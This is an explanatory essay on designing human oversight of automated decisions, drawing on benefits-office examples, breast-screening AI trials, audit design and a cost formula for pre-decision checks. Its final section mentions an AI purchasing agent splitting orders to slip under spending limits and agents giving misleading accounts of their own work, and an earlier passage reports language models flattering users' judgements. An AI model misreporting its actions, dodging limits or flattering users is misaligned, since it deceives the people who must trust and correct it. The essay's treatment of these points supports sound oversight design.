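The office should also expect the results in the right-hand column if it picked the 1,000 claims at random, because a tenth of the claims would contain about a tenth of the errors. A thousand hours of careful reading would then reduce the number of errors by only 16. More generally, if the deferred claims contain n errors, reviewers fix 0.7n of them and add 0.02 × (1,000 − n) new ones, so 520 − 0.72n wrong decisions remain.

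If reviewers spent six minutes on every claim, with the same 2% rate of wrong overrides, they would have to catch 77% of all errors to match the total of 304 wrong decisions. They catch fewer than that even with an hour per claim. To match 484, they would need to catch only 41%. Deferral is therefore a much better use of their time if the machine's confidence scores are lower for claims it is more likely to get wrong, and may be a worse one if they aren't. The office can check this by having officials decide afresh a sample of claims with high scores and a sample with low ones. If the machine's error rates in the two samples are about the same, the scores are no use for choosing which claims to defer.

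Even an accurate confidence score doesn't show how well the reviewer would do. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed training a model to take the human decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses into account. Let m be the chance that the machine is wrong about a claim, h the chance that the reviewer is wrong, and k the reduction in the chance of error needed to offset the work of a review. The office should send the claim to the reviewer when m − h is greater than k.

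Suppose k is 5%. The machine has a 40% chance of misreading a smudged form, but the reviewer can't read it either and has a 38% chance of error. The gain of two points doesn't justify a review, and the office would do better to ask for a clean copy. On a legible form about an unusual job, the machine has a 15% chance of error and the reviewer 3%. The office should send this claim to the reviewer, even though the machine is more confident about it than about the smudged form.

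Neither rule would send the hospital claim to a person, because the machine applied the rulebook correctly and nothing in the case made its answer uncertain. The office would need a separate rule, such as one that sends a person every late claim with a medical note attached. It should also check who has to wait for a human decision, because a machine's confidence will probably be lower for people whose circumstances were rare in its training data.

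### What breast screening trials have found

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on where to place people. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, though fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could choose which mammograms need two readers.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms.

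The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

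| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the trial narrowly passed that test.

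Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but judging by the rates, that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial can't yet separate these possibilities, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from allocating readers and how much from the marks on the scans.

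Other researchers have tried putting people in different positions. In the studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews, the AI most often replaces one of the two readers, and a specialist settles disagreements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, this arrangement found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, within the study's margin. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which human readers decided without seeing the AI's result. Senior readers then looked again at any scan the humans had cleared and the AI had flagged.

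England is now testing an arrangement similar to MASAI's on a larger scale. In November 2026 it began inviting women to the EDITH trial, which aims to include nearly 700,000 over three years at 30 sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Two specialists currently check each woman's images. The trial will test whether one specialist with AI is enough for most women. It has no results yet.

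A benefits office can also let a machine allocate staff attention, but it has no equivalent of the interval cancer, which is diagnosed between screenings and can reveal a missed case. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and doctors record the diagnosis. If a wrongly refused claimant gives up, as some may, the office will have no record of the mistake.

### Designing audits and appeals

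An audit can supply some of that missing information. If the office picks 400 of its 10,000 decisions at random and officials decide each claim afresh, an error rate of 5% would show up as about 20 errors. Chance alone would make the estimate uncertain by about two percentage points either way. At 15 minutes a claim, the audit would take 100 hours, and an equally precise one would take about as long if the office handled 100,000 claims.

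Rare problems are much harder to find this way. Suppose the office refuses ten hospital patients a month for missing a deadline. A random audit of 400 decisions has only a one-in-three chance of including any of them. If the office instead draws all 400 from its 2,000 refusals, the chance is about 89%. It would still need to audit a smaller sample of approvals, because auditors who look only at refusals can't find wrongful payments.

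Auditors also need permission to question the rule, or they will approve all ten refusals. Their form could include a question about whether anything in the file made the result seem unfair, and someone with the power to change the rule would have to read the answers.

Appeals bring in facts that no auditor has, because the claimant knows what happened to him. The official who hears an appeal should not be the one who made the decision, and it would help if she read the claimant's documents before the machine's recommendation. If the office can afford to, it could keep paying existing claimants until she decides. Otherwise a claimant may lose his home before he wins his appeal.

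The office can also use each appeal to find similar cases. If the hospital patient wins, the office could search its records for other late claims with a medical note and reopen them. At ten a month, that would be about 120 people from the past year, most of whom may never have considered appealing.

### Layers of oversight, and the people around them

An audit or appeal helps future claimants only if its findings reach someone who can act on them. In Gaube and colleagues' layered framework, the caseworker who corrects individual claims provides real-time oversight, the analyst who looks for patterns provides systemic oversight, and the compliance officer provides compliance oversight. They can also pass problems to one another. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order a model to be retrained based on patients' reports.

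People in each layer go through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Gaube and colleagues list conditions for doing this well. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the hospital claim, if the summary on her screen leaves out the doctor's note, the information isn't available, and training her to be more alert won't help. If the note is there but she has a minute to read the file, she may not notice it. If she reads it and thinks illness is no excuse, the problem is her interpretation. She must also be able and willing to intervene, with the authority to do so and an intervention that is feasible in the time she has.

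The framework comes with a template for recording who does what. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down the roles showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which is useful to know before launch.

Isabella Banks thinks this kind of design needs to take more account of how people deal with one another. In *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026), she argues that professionals develop expertise through their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect, rather than carrying it with them and applying it to any machine. A caseworker unsure about a late claim might once have asked the colleague at the next desk. If the machine gives her a confident answer, she may not ask, and neither of them learns from the case.

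Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. She worries that professionals will become less willing to hear criticism from colleagues. Her essay is an argument and doesn't test whether closer relationships make oversight more accurate. But it identifies practical details that a diagram of the system would leave out, such as whether a caseworker knows which developer to call when the system keeps getting handwritten dates wrong.

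A small field study gives the relational view some support. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides their usual teaching, the tutors read conversations between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students on a statistics course, and commented on the AI's answers. The tutors found this work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

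In the ninth week, the researchers added features to the tutors' screens. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read, and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other, which they had already been doing privately. They still doubted that their work mattered, understandably, since the researchers had used their comments to change the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't compensate when overseers' reports don't affect what the system does. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes the tutors found, so it is better evidence of what oversight is like for the people doing it than of how well it works.

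### Deciding first, pausing and planted cases

Some interfaces are designed to make people think before they accept a recommendation. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make a meal healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing an explanation did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

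German radiologists have used a version of deciding first on real patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared about 261,000 women whose scans were read by at least one radiologist with AI support with about 201,000 whose scans were read without it. The software tagged some scans as normal in the work list. For highly suspicious scans, it issued an alert only after the radiologist had read the scan and judged it clear.

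Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalls were no more common. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the delayed alert. The 204 diagnoses do show that people can reach their own view first and still benefit from an AI alert afterwards.

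Deciding first may also make people reluctant to change their answer. In the kidney trial, doctors who had answered first corrected fewer than half of the errors that GPT-5's suggestion could have fixed. The measure therefore suits settings where people accept too much bad advice, and may do harm where they reject too much good advice. It also takes time, since reviewers have to work out their own answer. A 30-second pause on all 10,000 claims would take up only 83 hours of the benefits office's time a month, but it wouldn't ensure that caseworkers used the pause to consider the claim.

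Planted cases address a different problem, which is that people tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, both to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they find.

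Mitchell and colleagues include planted errors in a long list of proposals for people who oversee AI agents, but they don't test the proposals. They warn that records of what each reviewer missed are a form of workplace surveillance, and that once managers use them to judge staff, people will work to improve their scores. A benefits reviewer might learn that planted errors are always wrong dates and stop looking for anything else. Varying the planted errors would help, and so would keeping the results out of decisions about pay.

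### Taking people out, or keeping the machine out

If a machine is accurate and people add errors, the simplest design is to have nobody review individual decisions. This makes decisions faster, costs less, and avoids reviews that are only a formality. A few medical systems already come close. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes software that detects eye disease without a specialist checking the images. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it correctly identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and 90.7% of those who didn't.

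The German screening data show what might happen if radiologists stopped reading the scans that AI tags as normal. The AI group had 154,891 such scans. Radiologists found cancer in 20 of these women and recalled another 1,885 for tests that found none. Automatic clearance would have missed the 20 cancers, about 1% of all those found in the group, and spared the 1,885 women a false alarm. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that overall detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. This estimate comes from a model, since radiologists did read these scans, and it can't include cancers that both they and the AI missed. It is still a serious argument for fully automating the easiest scans, perhaps with the time saved going to the difficult ones.

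Full automation in this sense still needs people elsewhere, to set the threshold for "normal", audit a sample of cleared scans and watch for changes when a hospital buys a new scanner. Full automation is easiest to defend when the task is narrow, the true answer eventually becomes known, and the machine has outperformed the people it would replace on cases like those it will handle.

The case against automation is strongest where these conditions are missing. If a council can't say what counts as a wrong decision about taking a child into care, it can't measure the machine's error rate, choose a threshold or audit a sample. A machine would also apply any mistaken assumption to every family, whereas different social workers make different mistakes. If the council makes only 30 of these decisions a year, automation may save too little time to justify even a small risk.

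The same council can't measure its social workers' error rate either, and they may be getting many cases wrong. In the child protection experiment described earlier, workers with an algorithm produced smaller disparities than workers without one, so refusing all help from machines can also harm people. An office unsure about using a system could run it for six months without acting on its output, then compare its answers with what staff decided and what happened next. It could also automate only the gathering of facts and leave the decision entirely to people.

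### A way to choose

Six features of a decision help show where people belong: how much is at stake, whether someone can undo a mistake, how quickly the decision must be made, how many such decisions there are, whether people's values conflict, and who has information the machine lacks.

People need to settle conflicts of values first, because until they do, nobody can say what the machine should aim for. If they can agree on a rule in advance, they should do so when the office sets its aims. If the conflict takes a new form in each case, as it does in sentencing, a person should decide each case.

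Speed then rules some positions out. When a decision has to take effect within a second, nobody can approve it, and people can only set limits beforehand and put things right afterwards. When there is time, the question is whether a check before the decision is worth more than a remedy later. Let q be the chance that a check corrects a mistake, minus the chance that it introduces one. Let H be the harm a mistake does if it stands, r the average share of that harm that a later remedy would repair, and k the cost of the check, including delay. A person should check first if

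q × (1 − r) × H > k.

For a parking fine, suppose q is 5%, a mistake costs the driver £60, and refunds repair 90% of the harm. Checking first is then worth 30p a fine, which is less than a minute of an official's time costs. For a refused disability claim, suppose q is 10%, a mistake does £5,000 of harm, and appeals repair only 60% of it, because some people never appeal and back pay doesn't undo an eviction. Checking first is then worth £200 a claim. These figures are guesses, and some harms can't be measured in money, but the formula is still useful because it shows which guess matters most. If nearly every claimant appealed and won in time, much of the case for checking first would disappear.

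The volume of cases limits how much people can check. An office should divide its available hours by its number of cases, and if that leaves less time per case than a proper check takes, it has to choose which cases to check instead of approving them all. The last feature is extra information, and the person who has it is often outside the office.

| | Card payment | Disability claim | AI agent's purchase |
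|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually low | High | Depend on the price |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Usually | Only partly | Depends on the seller |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Weeks | Minutes or days |
| Volume | Enormous | Thousands a month | Dozens a month |
| Conflict of values | Mostly in setting the threshold | In the rules and in many cases | Usually small |
| Who knows more than the machine | The cardholder | The claimant and her doctor | The owner |
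| Main places for people | Limits, audits and a fast appeal | Rules, refusals, audits and appeals | Limits, large purchases and a regular review |

### Card fraud

If a bank handles a million payments a day and its software flags 1% of them as suspicious, staff would need 500 hours a day to spend three minutes on each flagged payment. They would also know little that the software doesn't. The cardholder knows whether she is making the payment, so the bank can block it and message her to ask. She is then the person in the loop, and her decision takes a few seconds.

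The bank's directors should set the threshold for blocking a payment. Analysts can audit a sample of blocked payments to see whether the system keeps blocking the same kind of customer, such as people who send money abroad. A customer whose card fails at a pharmacy late at night can't wait for an audit, so the bank also needs a phone line staffed by someone who can lift the block at once.

### Disability claims

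Ministers and legislators should set the rules on what counts as being able to work, preferably after hearing from disabled people. The machine can assemble the file and approve clear claims by itself. A person should decide every proposed refusal, because a human check is most useful there.

With the same 1,000 hours a month, the office could spend 20 minutes on each of 2,000 proposed refusals (667 hours), half an hour on each of 400 appeals (200 hours) and 15 minutes on each of 400 approvals in an audit (100 hours). That would leave 33 hours to discuss the results of the appeals and audits. Twenty minutes is short for a thick medical file, so the office might use the machine to sort the refusals, then give the simple ones less time.

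Reviewers could read the claimant's own documents and note a provisional answer before they open the system's recommendation. If that takes too long for every refusal, they could do it for one in five, which would also keep them in practice. The hospital patient's late claim would now reach someone with time to read the doctor's note, but she would still have to refuse the claim unless the rules let her act on the note.

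### An AI agent's purchases

Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent order its supplies and book its travel. The agent makes 60 purchases a month, and the owner could approve each one. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests she would soon approve them without looking, so she should save her attention for the purchases that matter.

She might let the agent buy anything refundable under £50 from a list of sellers she knows. If 54 of the 60 purchases qualify, she has to approve only six. She also needs a monthly cap, because the agent could split a £450 order into ten orders of £45, either by accident or because a deceptive web page misled it. Her bank or card provider should enforce both limits, so that they hold even if the agent fails to follow its instructions.

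For the six larger purchases, Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing the user alternatives to choose between, instead of one option to accept or reject. The owner would see three flights with their prices and refund terms, and would have to think at least briefly about which she wants. An employee who approves purchases for her shouldn't gain from them.

She can review the small purchases in one batch each week. She should check the receipts and bank records instead of the agent's summary, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. If she finds an unwanted printer, she can send it back. A mistaken bank transfer might be impossible to recover by then, so the agent shouldn't be able to transfer money without her approval.
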